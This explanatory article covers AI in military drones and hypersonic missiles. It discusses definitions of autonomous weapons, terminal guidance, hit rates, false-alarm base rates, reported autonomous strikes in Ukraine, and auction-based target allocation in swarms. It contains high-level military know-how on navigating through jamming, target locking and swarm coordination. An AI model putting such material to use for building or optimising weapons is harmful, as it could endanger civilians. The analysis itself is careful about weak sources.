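# AI in Autonomous Drones and Hypersonic Weapons, and the Debate over Human Control

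## What are autonomous drones, hypersonic weapons and lethal autonomous weapons?

Autonomous drones are uncrewed aircraft that perform some tasks without a pilot's commands. In many of them, a person picks the target and software only steers the drone into it. A few can also pick the target. These belong to a wider class that diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which also includes certain guns, missiles and mines. LAWS need not contain any artificial intelligence (AI). Hypersonic weapons are missiles that manoeuvre inside the atmosphere at five times the speed of sound or more. The term describes how a missile flies, not whether a person or software chose its target.

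Armed forces are using or testing AI to steer drones, coordinate groups of them, propose targets to commanders, and track or guide very fast missiles. Public debate tends to treat these uses as one issue, but much of the dispute over human control is about the narrower question of whether a person or a machine decides what the weapon will hit.

### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* splits an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call the sequence the "kill chain".

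Suppose a missile launcher drives out of a wood. Finding it means detecting something that may be worth attacking. Fixing it means identifying it and pinning down its position, usually by turning more sensors on it. Tracking it means keeping it in view. If the sensors lose it under a bridge, the crew has to fix it again and perhaps find it again. The U.S. Air Force calls the next step "target", and writers on autonomy call it selection. Staff decide what effect they want and which weapon could produce it, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and get approval. This can take longer than any other step. Engaging means confirming that the target is hostile and carrying out the strike. Assessing means looking at the result and deciding whether to strike again.

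The steps can overlap. An armed drone that spots the launcher with its own camera finds and fixes it almost at the same time. The whole chain may have to run in minutes.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by hand into the target, using the view from its camera. People carry out every step of the attack. The drone's weak point is its radio link, which electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving the signals that weapons depend on) can cut before the drone arrives.

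An AI-guided drone gets around that problem by automating the tracking and the last part of the engagement. A person still finds, identifies and selects the target. Once the pilot marks it on the screen, image-recognition software stores its appearance and tracks it even if it moves. The drone then steers itself the rest of the way, which engineers call terminal guidance. As of June 2025, drones of this type in Russian and Ukrainian service could not tell targets apart on their own, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

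A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it and explodes. The term doesn't specify how autonomous the weapon is. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 up to the final dive, although the weapon could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. Other loitering munitions also search for and select targets themselves.

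An autonomous weapon uses software to identify, select and engage targets after a person activates it. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, may be one. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security notes reports that it can perform all three steps without an operator. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who similarly describes Russian drones that classify and select targets and strike without human authorisation. Both descriptions come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and neither establishes how often the software selected the target in combat.

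| Step | Piloted FPV drone | AI-guided drone | Loitering munition | Autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Person | Person | Person or software, by model | Software |
| Identify | Person | Person | Person or software, by model | Software |
| Track | Person | Software, after a person locks the target | Person or software, by model | Software |
| Select | Person | Person | Person or software, by model | Software |
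| Engage | Person steers to impact | Software steers the last stretch | Often software in the final dive | Software |
| Assess | Person | Person | Person | Usually a person, afterwards |

"Select" means something different for a weapon than for an air force staff. When the staff select a target, they weigh its value against the harm and the law. A weapon selects a target when its software matches a sensor reading to a stored description, or "target profile", such as the shape of a type of vehicle or its heat or radar signature. The software does not weigh value, harm or law, so people have to do that earlier, when they activate the weapon, for targets they have not yet seen.

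### Where the line runs

The term "target profile" comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that someone has already defined, does not qualify. The user of an autonomous weapon therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, a point the ICRC (2026) has since added to its description of these weapons.

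The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026, contains nearly the same test. It calls a weapon "semi-autonomous", even if it is an AI-guided drone, when it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a particular model of tank does not count as a group. An operator who sends drones against eight tanks on a certain road has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends them against any tank of a certain model has left the drones to select them.

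Even this is hard to apply in some cases. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm (drones that share information and divide up tasks) at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the drones hunt for individual tanks in the area. The directive does not settle whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

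A decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve. It may do most of the finding and identifying, but it falls outside the ICRC definition because it applies no force.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the same boundary by the person's role. With a person "in the loop", the weapon cannot strike until someone selects the target or approves the strike. With a person "on the loop", the weapon can strike by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people "out of the loop", nobody can step in after activation, as with a buried mine or a self-targeting drone that has lost its radio link. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

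The second match means that a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous under the American directive. The Department of Defense requires a design that lets operators intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the strike proceeds unless the supervisor stops it, whereas a weapon with a person in the loop needs that person's approval to strike.

The same drone can be used as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon. The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. According to Just Security, the drone could act as an autonomous weapon, but its design and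 operating procedures reportedly make it semi-autonomous in use. An armed force that wanted to drop the approval step would have to change a setting or a rule, but would not need a new aircraft.

The Department of Defense requires the same senior approval for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as for autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if its makers intend none of its modes to work autonomously.

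It is hard for outside observers to establish whether a drone was operating autonomously or under human control in a particular attack. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out Kargu-2 strikes.

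### Automation before AI

Autonomous weapons do not require machine learning. The ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since whoever lays a mine does not choose who or what sets it off. The American directive excludes mines, which is one reason counts of autonomous weapons differ. Navies have long used close-in weapon systems such as Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that detects, tracks and shoots at missiles about to hit the ship. An operator supervises and can cancel the attack. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emissions and destroys the radars. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

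These weapons have drawn less objection than drones that hunt for vehicles or people, largely because of the conditions in which they are used. The ICRC finds that armed forces currently use autonomous weapons generally only against military objects such as incoming projectiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, and their wider use harmed civilians so much that states wrote separate treaties about them.

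Target profiles also used to be simple, based on fairly distinctive signals such as a radar emission or an object closing fast on a ship. With image recognition, a profile can describe targets that look much more like their civilian counterparts, such as military trucks, and a weapon can be sent to search for them. The ICRC sees investment moving towards such offensive weapons, and towards more kinds of target and more situations of use.

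### Hypersonic weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), a report for the US Congress, defines hypersonic weapons as manoeuvring weapons that fly at Mach 5 or faster, which is at least five times the speed of sound, or about a mile (1.6 kilometres) per second. There are two types. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from the rocket that launches it and glides to its target without an engine. A hypersonic cruise missile is powered by a scramjet, an engine that takes in air at supersonic speed and burns fuel in it.

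The important difference between a hypersonic glider and a ballistic warhead is the path, not the speed. Any warhead on a medium- or long-range rocket travels at Mach 5 or more, and a glider reaches its target no sooner than a ballistic warhead would, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Once its rocket has burned out, a ballistic warhead coasts along an arc, and a defender who observes part of the arc can calculate the rest, including roughly where it ends. A glider can turn after release, so a defender who sees the launch, as is likely, cannot work out the route from it and struggles to tell what the target is or where to send an interceptor.

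Many hypersonic weapons fly lower than ballistic missiles. Ground-based radars therefore detect them late in flight, and the defence may get only one chance to intercept them (Sayler, 2024, *Hypersonic Weapons*). Late detection also leaves people less time to decide on a response.

Russia has put its Avangard glider, which carries a nuclear warhead, on long-range SS-19 missiles. China has deployed the DF-17, a missile with a range of perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres that can carry a glider. American designs mostly carry conventional warheads, which need better guidance because they have to land closer to the target than nuclear ones to destroy it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts doubt the gliders change much. They argue that countries with ballistic missiles could already hit American forces and territory, and that a nuclear warhead that manoeuvres adds little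 to that threat.

A hypersonic missile that flies to a target people chose before launch is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how much software it uses to stay on course.

### The rules and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. The ICRC sets out three of its rules that come up constantly in arguments about autonomy. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break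 either of the other two rules.

States negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block an agreement. They put lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) on their agenda in 2013, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which meets in Geneva and drafts possible rules.

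The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft circulated by the group's chair, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. States still dispute this wording. The description includes weapons for which an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. It also includes weapons that only damage objects, so the talks are not limited to weapons that kill, despite the word "lethal". The draft places the duties of international humanitarian law on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The entire draft remains provisional until the group agrees on all of it.

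## How do drones strike without a pilot, and how well does it work?

A piloted drone gets its position from navigation satellites and uses a radio link to send video to the pilot and receive commands. Electronic warfare can drown out both signals, and a hill or a building can also block the pilot's link. To strike without these signals, a drone usually relies on a camera and software to find its position and follow the target. Navigation by camera is decades old, but terminal guidance, which steers the drone in its final approach to the target, is newer on small, cheap drones. The hit rates that people quote for it come from interviews, not trials. By mid-2026, Russia and Ukraine were also testing drones whose software picks the target.

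### Finding the way without satellites

The simplest fallback is inertial navigation, which needs no camera. The drone's computer starts from the last position it got from the satellites and adds every movement that its compass, altimeter and motion sensors have measured since. Measurement errors also add up. A drone that flies one degree off course for 100 kilometres ends up about 1.7 kilometres to one side.

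A camera can correct much of that. One method, visual odometry, tracks distinctive points on the ground from frame to frame and calculates the drone's movement from how they shift. It needs no map, but it gets harder at greater heights, where less detail is visible. The American manufacturer Skydio could at first use it only below 30 metres and later reached 300, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, which means many of its figures come from people who make or use the equipment.

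The other method compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Each match gives a fresh position and removes the error that has built up. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The equipment has since become smaller and cheaper. The control unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms and uses a processor that runs at roughly 25 megahertz. A newer Russian module for the same task, the Susanin, uses a computer the size of a credit card. Russia puts it in the small, cheap Molniya drone as well as in the larger Geran-4 and Geran-5.

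This part of the technology works well enough for long flights through jamming. Ukrainian long-range drones cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide, usually on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. In a 2024 demonstration for the Ukrainian military, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI flew about 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike.

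A drone can navigate by itself without choosing or hitting its target by itself. CSIS cites reports that one Ukrainian long-range drone, the Lyutyi, carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flew parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly steered the final approach. One operator described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with the target and a minute-by-minute description of the flight.

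### Locking a target

An FPV pilot whose drone has a terminal-guidance module still flies most of the mission. CSIS describes the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. If the drone meets jamming on the way, a cruise mode holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has marked a target, the software searches for it in each new frame and corrects the drone's course. While the link holds, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weaker part of the vehicle.

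A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the aircraft. A neural network, a program that has learned patterns from examples, keeps updating the target's outline as the target moves. In early 2025 the module cost about $50 to $100.

The lock is useful largely because Russian forces place portable jammers around valuable equipment. These jammers reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from farther away no longer needs its pilot when it enters the jammed zone. The lock also avoids the delay in the radio link, which can reach two to three seconds. A truck driving at 60 kilometres per hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot steers toward where it used to be.

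Terminal guidance does not help a drone that loses its connection to the pilot before anyone has seen the target. Larger jammers can cause this because they cover much wider areas. In 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russian jamming along the front line, rather than near the target, made it hard to keep a connection after launch. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. Jammers cannot disrupt the signal in the cable, so the pilot stays in control until the end of the flight. Both armies turned to such drones in 2024 and early 2025 while they struggled to make machine vision work. The other solution is to let the software search for the target too, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

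### What cheap cameras and small computers miss

A drone that explodes when it hits its target can't carry an expensive computer. Ukrainian developers therefore use small neural networks that run on cheap chips, and train them on small sets of images so they can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its equipment. Many FPV drones still use analogue cameras, which are cheap and reliable but have poor resolution.

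The number of pixels a target covers depends on the drone's camera and its distance from the target. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view and 640 pixels across the frame, the frame spans two kilometres at a distance of one kilometre, so a tank seven metres long covers about two pixels. At 100 metres, it covers about 22. With more zoom, the tank would cover more pixels, but the drone would see less of its surroundings.

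Developers disagree about how far away drones can recognise a target and how well they can hit a moving one. CSIS puts the average recognition range at one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions, and manufacturers told it that their drones could hit vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 kilometres per hour. But a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble homing in on anything that moved. The manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said it worked acceptably mainly on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Different cameras may partly explain the different figures, but a manufacturer has little reason to criticise its own products, so I would not treat the one-kilometre average as typical of cheap FPV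 drones.

Changes in the scene cause other failures. When a vehicle drives into shadow, its brightness and contrast change, and a tracker that relies on them may start following something else. Fog, rain, snow and darkness hide detail from ordinary and infrared cameras, and dense city streets contain many objects that resemble the target. Software that performs well in a controlled setting is less precise in these conditions. Both armies also use inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. CSIS says AI can spot decoys that fool people, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for the same software. Developers have to keep retraining it as the decoys improve.

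Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet loitering munition lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. The video can't show which object the software mistook for another.

Even if the drone stays locked on its target, it may not do much damage. Operators expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, so the drone will probably reach the tank but may miss the thin armour that a good pilot would aim for.

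### Hit rates

Operators told CSIS that most small, cheap FPV drones succeed in about 10–15% of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30–50%. According to the CSIS study, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed with those figures.

The chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single drone does. Taking the middle of each range:

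| | Chance per drone | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Average number used per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical manual control | 15% | 15 | 6.7 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | 5 | 2.5 |
| AI guidance | 75% | 2 | 1.3 |

The study also reports that units with AI guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits these results. If these results hold, the module saves a typical crew thirteen drones per target but an expert crew only three. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in between half an hour and a day, so an army short of good pilots has the most to gain.

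The formula overstates the drones' chance of success because it assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others. A jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next few, and a decoy that fools one copy of the software can fool every copy.

The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. Nobody randomly assigned similar missions to drones with and without the module. Some interviewees work for companies in the business, and units that get new equipment early may differ from the rest. It is also unclear which missions count. Suppose jamming, terrain or breakdowns stop 40% of drones before the pilot can lock a target, and 80% of the rest hit. The success rate is 80% if a unit counts only the drones that locked a target, but 48% if it counts every launch. Comparing the 80% figure with a manual rate for all launches would exaggerate what the software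 adds.

I find it credible that the module helps, because it removes causes of failure that everyone agrees on, such as the delay and the loss of signal in the last few hundred metres. How much it helps is much less certain, because few units had had the chance to find out by the time of the interviews. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither army had used such drones at scale. By January 2026 they were increasingly common at the front, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

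### False alarms

Once software has to look for targets by itself, it should be judged by how often the drone attacks the wrong thing as well as by its hit rate.

A detector is a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures. It scores the objects in each frame by how closely they resemble the categories in its training data, and the drone treats any score above a threshold as a detection. A lower threshold finds more real targets but also flags more objects that are not targets.

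Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area, 100 of them military and the rest civilian. A detector that catches 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones flags 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones. About two-thirds of the vehicles it flags are civilian, even though it classifies 98% of all the vehicles correctly.

The mix of traffic causes this. On a stretch of front where half of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the same detector would correctly flag 4,750 of them and wrongly flag 100 civilian vehicles, so about 98% of the flagged vehicles would be military. To reach 90% in the first area, the developers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2% to about 0.1%. A test result from the front is therefore a poor guide to how the drone would perform over a city.

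Published error rates are hard to use for the same reason. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound. That is excellent if it means that 1.6% of alerts are wrong, but if it means that 1.6% of harmless engine noises set off an alert, most alerts could be false.

A pilot who checks each flagged vehicle can reject many of the 198 if there is time and the picture is clear enough, but an autonomous weapon attacks whatever passes the threshold. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even a hypothetical error rate of 25% would not deter Russia, because it could make up for the errors with large numbers of cheap drones. The argument is plausible for an attacker who sees a wrong hit as a wasted drone, but using more drones would also mean more wrong hits.

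ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit, has categories for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. People are harder to classify than vehicles. A figure that looks like a soldier on camera could be a medic, someone surrendering or a civilian in similar clothes.

### Drones that choose the target

Kargu-2 drones may have attacked on their own in Libya in 2020, but this is still disputed, and their maker denies it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has since described a clearer case. He said that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode" in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones had no video feed or other link to an operator, and that his company has not repeated the trial.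 New Scientist published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for all of this, and drones without a link cannot send back a record of whom they hit. He said that everything the drones found in the area would be dead, which suggests that the software did not have to discriminate much. People had in effect declared the whole area a target, which could avoid harming civilians only if none were there.

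If his account is right, it is an exception to what CSIS found in March 2025, which was that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, that software performed particular tasks, and that people decided whether to engage. Even Ukraine's December 2024 assault near Lyptsi, which used dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, relied on remote control.

Testing increased in 2025. That May, a Ukrainian start-up announced the first autonomous missions of its GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the system could find and strike targets such as aircraft and air defences by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered the system's real autonomy and effectiveness unclear. In July 2026, after serving as defence minister, Fedorov said Ukraine was testing self-targeting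 systems in Russian-annexed Crimea. No deaths from the attacks there had come to light by late August, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of New York Times reporting.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

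The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a specific petrol station, and that once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

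The investigators had several reasons for thinking so. The drones had cameras but no antennas that a pilot could have used to steer them. This one flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defences picked up no radio signals from any of them, so the drones were not coordinating by radio either. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and officials said they could see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code that listed the types of object it was to attack.

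Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had come down largely intact, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. Nvidia agreed that the pictures showed Jetson Orins and said it does not sell them in Russia, although resellers offer them widely. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

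The computer alone would be weak evidence of autonomy, because the Vector reconnaissance drones that Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine carry the same Nvidia module, and the company says it keeps people in control of decisions. The missing antenna shows that no pilot was steering by radio, but a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need one either. The list of target types in its code separates this drone from a preprogrammed one, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them for evidence of that list. Kramer also quotes Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

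Headlines described the drone as fully autonomous. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believed the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar was slightly more careful, telling The New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

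Under the definitions of autonomous weapons in use, this is more of a borderline case than "fully autonomous" suggests. A person chose the petrol station. If the operators regarded the station as the target and the software only picked an aiming point within it, the drone did something close to terminal guidance. If it would have dived at any propane tank that came into view, including one in a neighbouring yard, the software selected the target. The reported code suggests that the software selected the target, because it listed types of object rather than one particular tank. The answer also affects who is legally responsible for the deaths.

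The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way in and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The software does not seem to have mistaken the three people killed for a target. A pilot might have hit the building too, but one with a working video link would have had a chance to see the building or the people and turn away.

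Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May, launching them in waves at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. In August, Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Markings on the module dated it to March 2025, after Western countries had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

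Russia has a fairly clear reason to want this. Without satellite links or a chain of radio relays, it can send long-range drones only against places whose coordinates it knows in advance. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that software which searches an area would let Russia also attack moving targets far behind the front. They say existing hardware and software can already do every step, so dropping the human check is a matter of choice. They may be right that a drone can attack without human approval, but the evidence on cameras and false alarms gives much less reason to think it would reliably attack the right target.

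### The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026

Five months later, a series of strikes on Kyiv showed how easily people can assume, without enough evidence, that an attack used AI. On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones against the city and its suburbs. They killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). The death toll over two days reached 13.

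That evening Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote that two electronic-warfare "domes" protected Kyiv, one blocking satellite navigation and the other cutting the radio control of Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia was using. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him as saying that the drones were therefore hitting the city practically "at random", using their autonomous guidance. The New Voice of Ukraine took this to mean that jamming had forced the drones to select targets with their on-board systems.

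Beskrestnov gave a more mundane explanation the next day. He wrote that the drones kept their course by inertial navigation, starting from the last satellite signal they had received. They approached at a height of five to eight kilometres, which even some expensive foreign missiles cannot reach, and then dropped so low to avoid radar that they flew into buildings. KP.UA's *Дрони атакують “куди попало”*, a Ukrainian news report on his clarification, adds that the jamming had left them without optical navigation too.

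If the second explanation is right, the drones that hit Kyiv followed a compass until they struck something and did not select targets, so the attacks are not evidence of autonomous weapons, although most of the coverage used the word "autonomous". Beskrestnov also said that Shaheds that lose remote guidance normally search for a target until their fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different procedure that day. The attacks do show that jamming is a limited defence for a city, because it can stop a drone from reaching its intended target, but the drone and its explosives still come down somewhere.

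### Interceptor drones

Defenders therefore have to shoot the drones down, and that is getting harder. Russia launched 77 drones the night before the 2 December attack, and 52 of them had jet engines (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*). Ukrainian Air Force data suggested that defenders stopped a smaller share of the jet drones than of the others, for the third night in a row. Ukraine also has to import missiles that are effective against Shaheds.

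Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, are one alternative. People still fly at least some of them; Beskrestnov named interceptor pilots among the thousands on duty over those days. Developers want to automate more of the work. The Fourth Law has described sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, scan the sky, and take off by themselves when an enemy FPV drone approached. Kokhanovskyy, the manufacturer behind the 2024 "Terminator" trial, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Both are still plans, so there is no data yet on how often such interceptors would hit.

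Targets should be easier to recognize in the air than on the ground. An incoming drone stands out against the sky, nobody is on board, and there is far less traffic to confuse it with. In these respects, an automatic interceptor resembles the guns that navies have long used against missiles. But Ukraine's own drones fly in the same airspace, and Ukrainian jammers already disrupt them often. An interceptor that attacks without human approval would have to distinguish Ukrainian drones from Russian ones, though both sides build them from similar parts and change the designs every few months.

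## How do drone swarms work, and have they been used in combat?

In a drone swarm, strictly defined, the drones share information in flight and divide the work among themselves. The swarms used in combat have been small, with Ukrainian units flying groups of three to eight drones since about 2024. News reports often call any large drone attack a swarm, but when Russia or Ukraine sends hundreds of drones in a night, that is a mass launch, in which each drone follows its own route or has its own pilot.

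### Swarms and mass launches

A hundred drones that take off together and fly preprogrammed routes are just a large salvo, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Ukrainian opinion article. Drones come close to being a swarm if they exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Planners can time preprogrammed routes so that the drones arrive from several directions at once. This may look like a swarm from the ground, although no drone has any information about the others.

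One way to tell a swarm from a mass launch is that when the defence shoots down a drone in a swarm, another drone takes over its target. In a mass launch, that target goes unattacked unless the planners assigned a spare.

Most of the big attacks in the war in Ukraine fail this test. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* (2026) reports the General Staff's claim that Ukrainian air defences destroyed 4,859 Shahed-type drones in October 2026. Yet Militarnyi finds no public evidence that Shaheds negotiate targets or regroup after losses. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) also uses "swarms" loosely, for the hundreds of Ukrainian drones that kept Russian air defences busy for hours one night in November. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 FPV drones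 that it had positioned deep inside Russia. Ukraine coordinated the attack through 18 months of planning, and the drones did not act as a group.

### Dividing up the work

The simplest way to coordinate drones is central control, in which one computer, on the ground or on a lead drone, collects every drone's position and sends orders. This computer has all the information, so it can calculate a very good plan, but if the enemy destroys it or jams its links, the group has no plan. Under distributed control, each drone makes its own decisions using data from its sensors and from neighbouring drones.

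Drones can move as a group by following a few local rules. Each drone matches the average speed and direction of its neighbours, moves away from any that are too close, and moves back towards them if it strays. Computer animators used such rules in the 1980s to draw flocks of birds. The rules keep a group together without a leader, but they don't determine which drone goes to which target.

Many designs settle that by auction. Each drone works out its own cost for a task, such as flight time or distance, and the lowest bid wins, as in *Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-Temporal Multi-Task Allocation* (2020). Suppose three drones bid their flight times, in minutes, for three targets:

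| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Each drone first claims the target it can reach soonest. A and B both claim target 1, and C claims target 3. When they exchange bids, A keeps target 1 because it can get there in 2 minutes, while B would take 3. B can't beat C's bid for target 3 either, so it takes target 2, which is 8 minutes away. The three flights add up to 14 minutes, and the last drone arrives after 8. The drones need no auctioneer because each one keeps its own list of winning bids and passes on any changes.

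A better plan would send A to target 2 and B to target 1. The flights would then total 11 minutes, and the last drone would arrive after 4 minutes. The auction doesn't produce this plan because it compares only the bids for each target, not where the losing drone would have to go instead. Switching to its second choice would add only two minutes to A's flight, but at least four to B's.

More elaborate auctions run for several rounds and raise the bid needed to win a contested target each time. They find the best plan when each drone takes one target, according to *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018). If a drone visits several targets and how easily it can reach each one depends on where it has just been, the auction no longer guarantees the best plan, and the result can be arbitrarily bad. This limitation matters for scouts and reusable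 bombers, but little for a drone that explodes on its first target.

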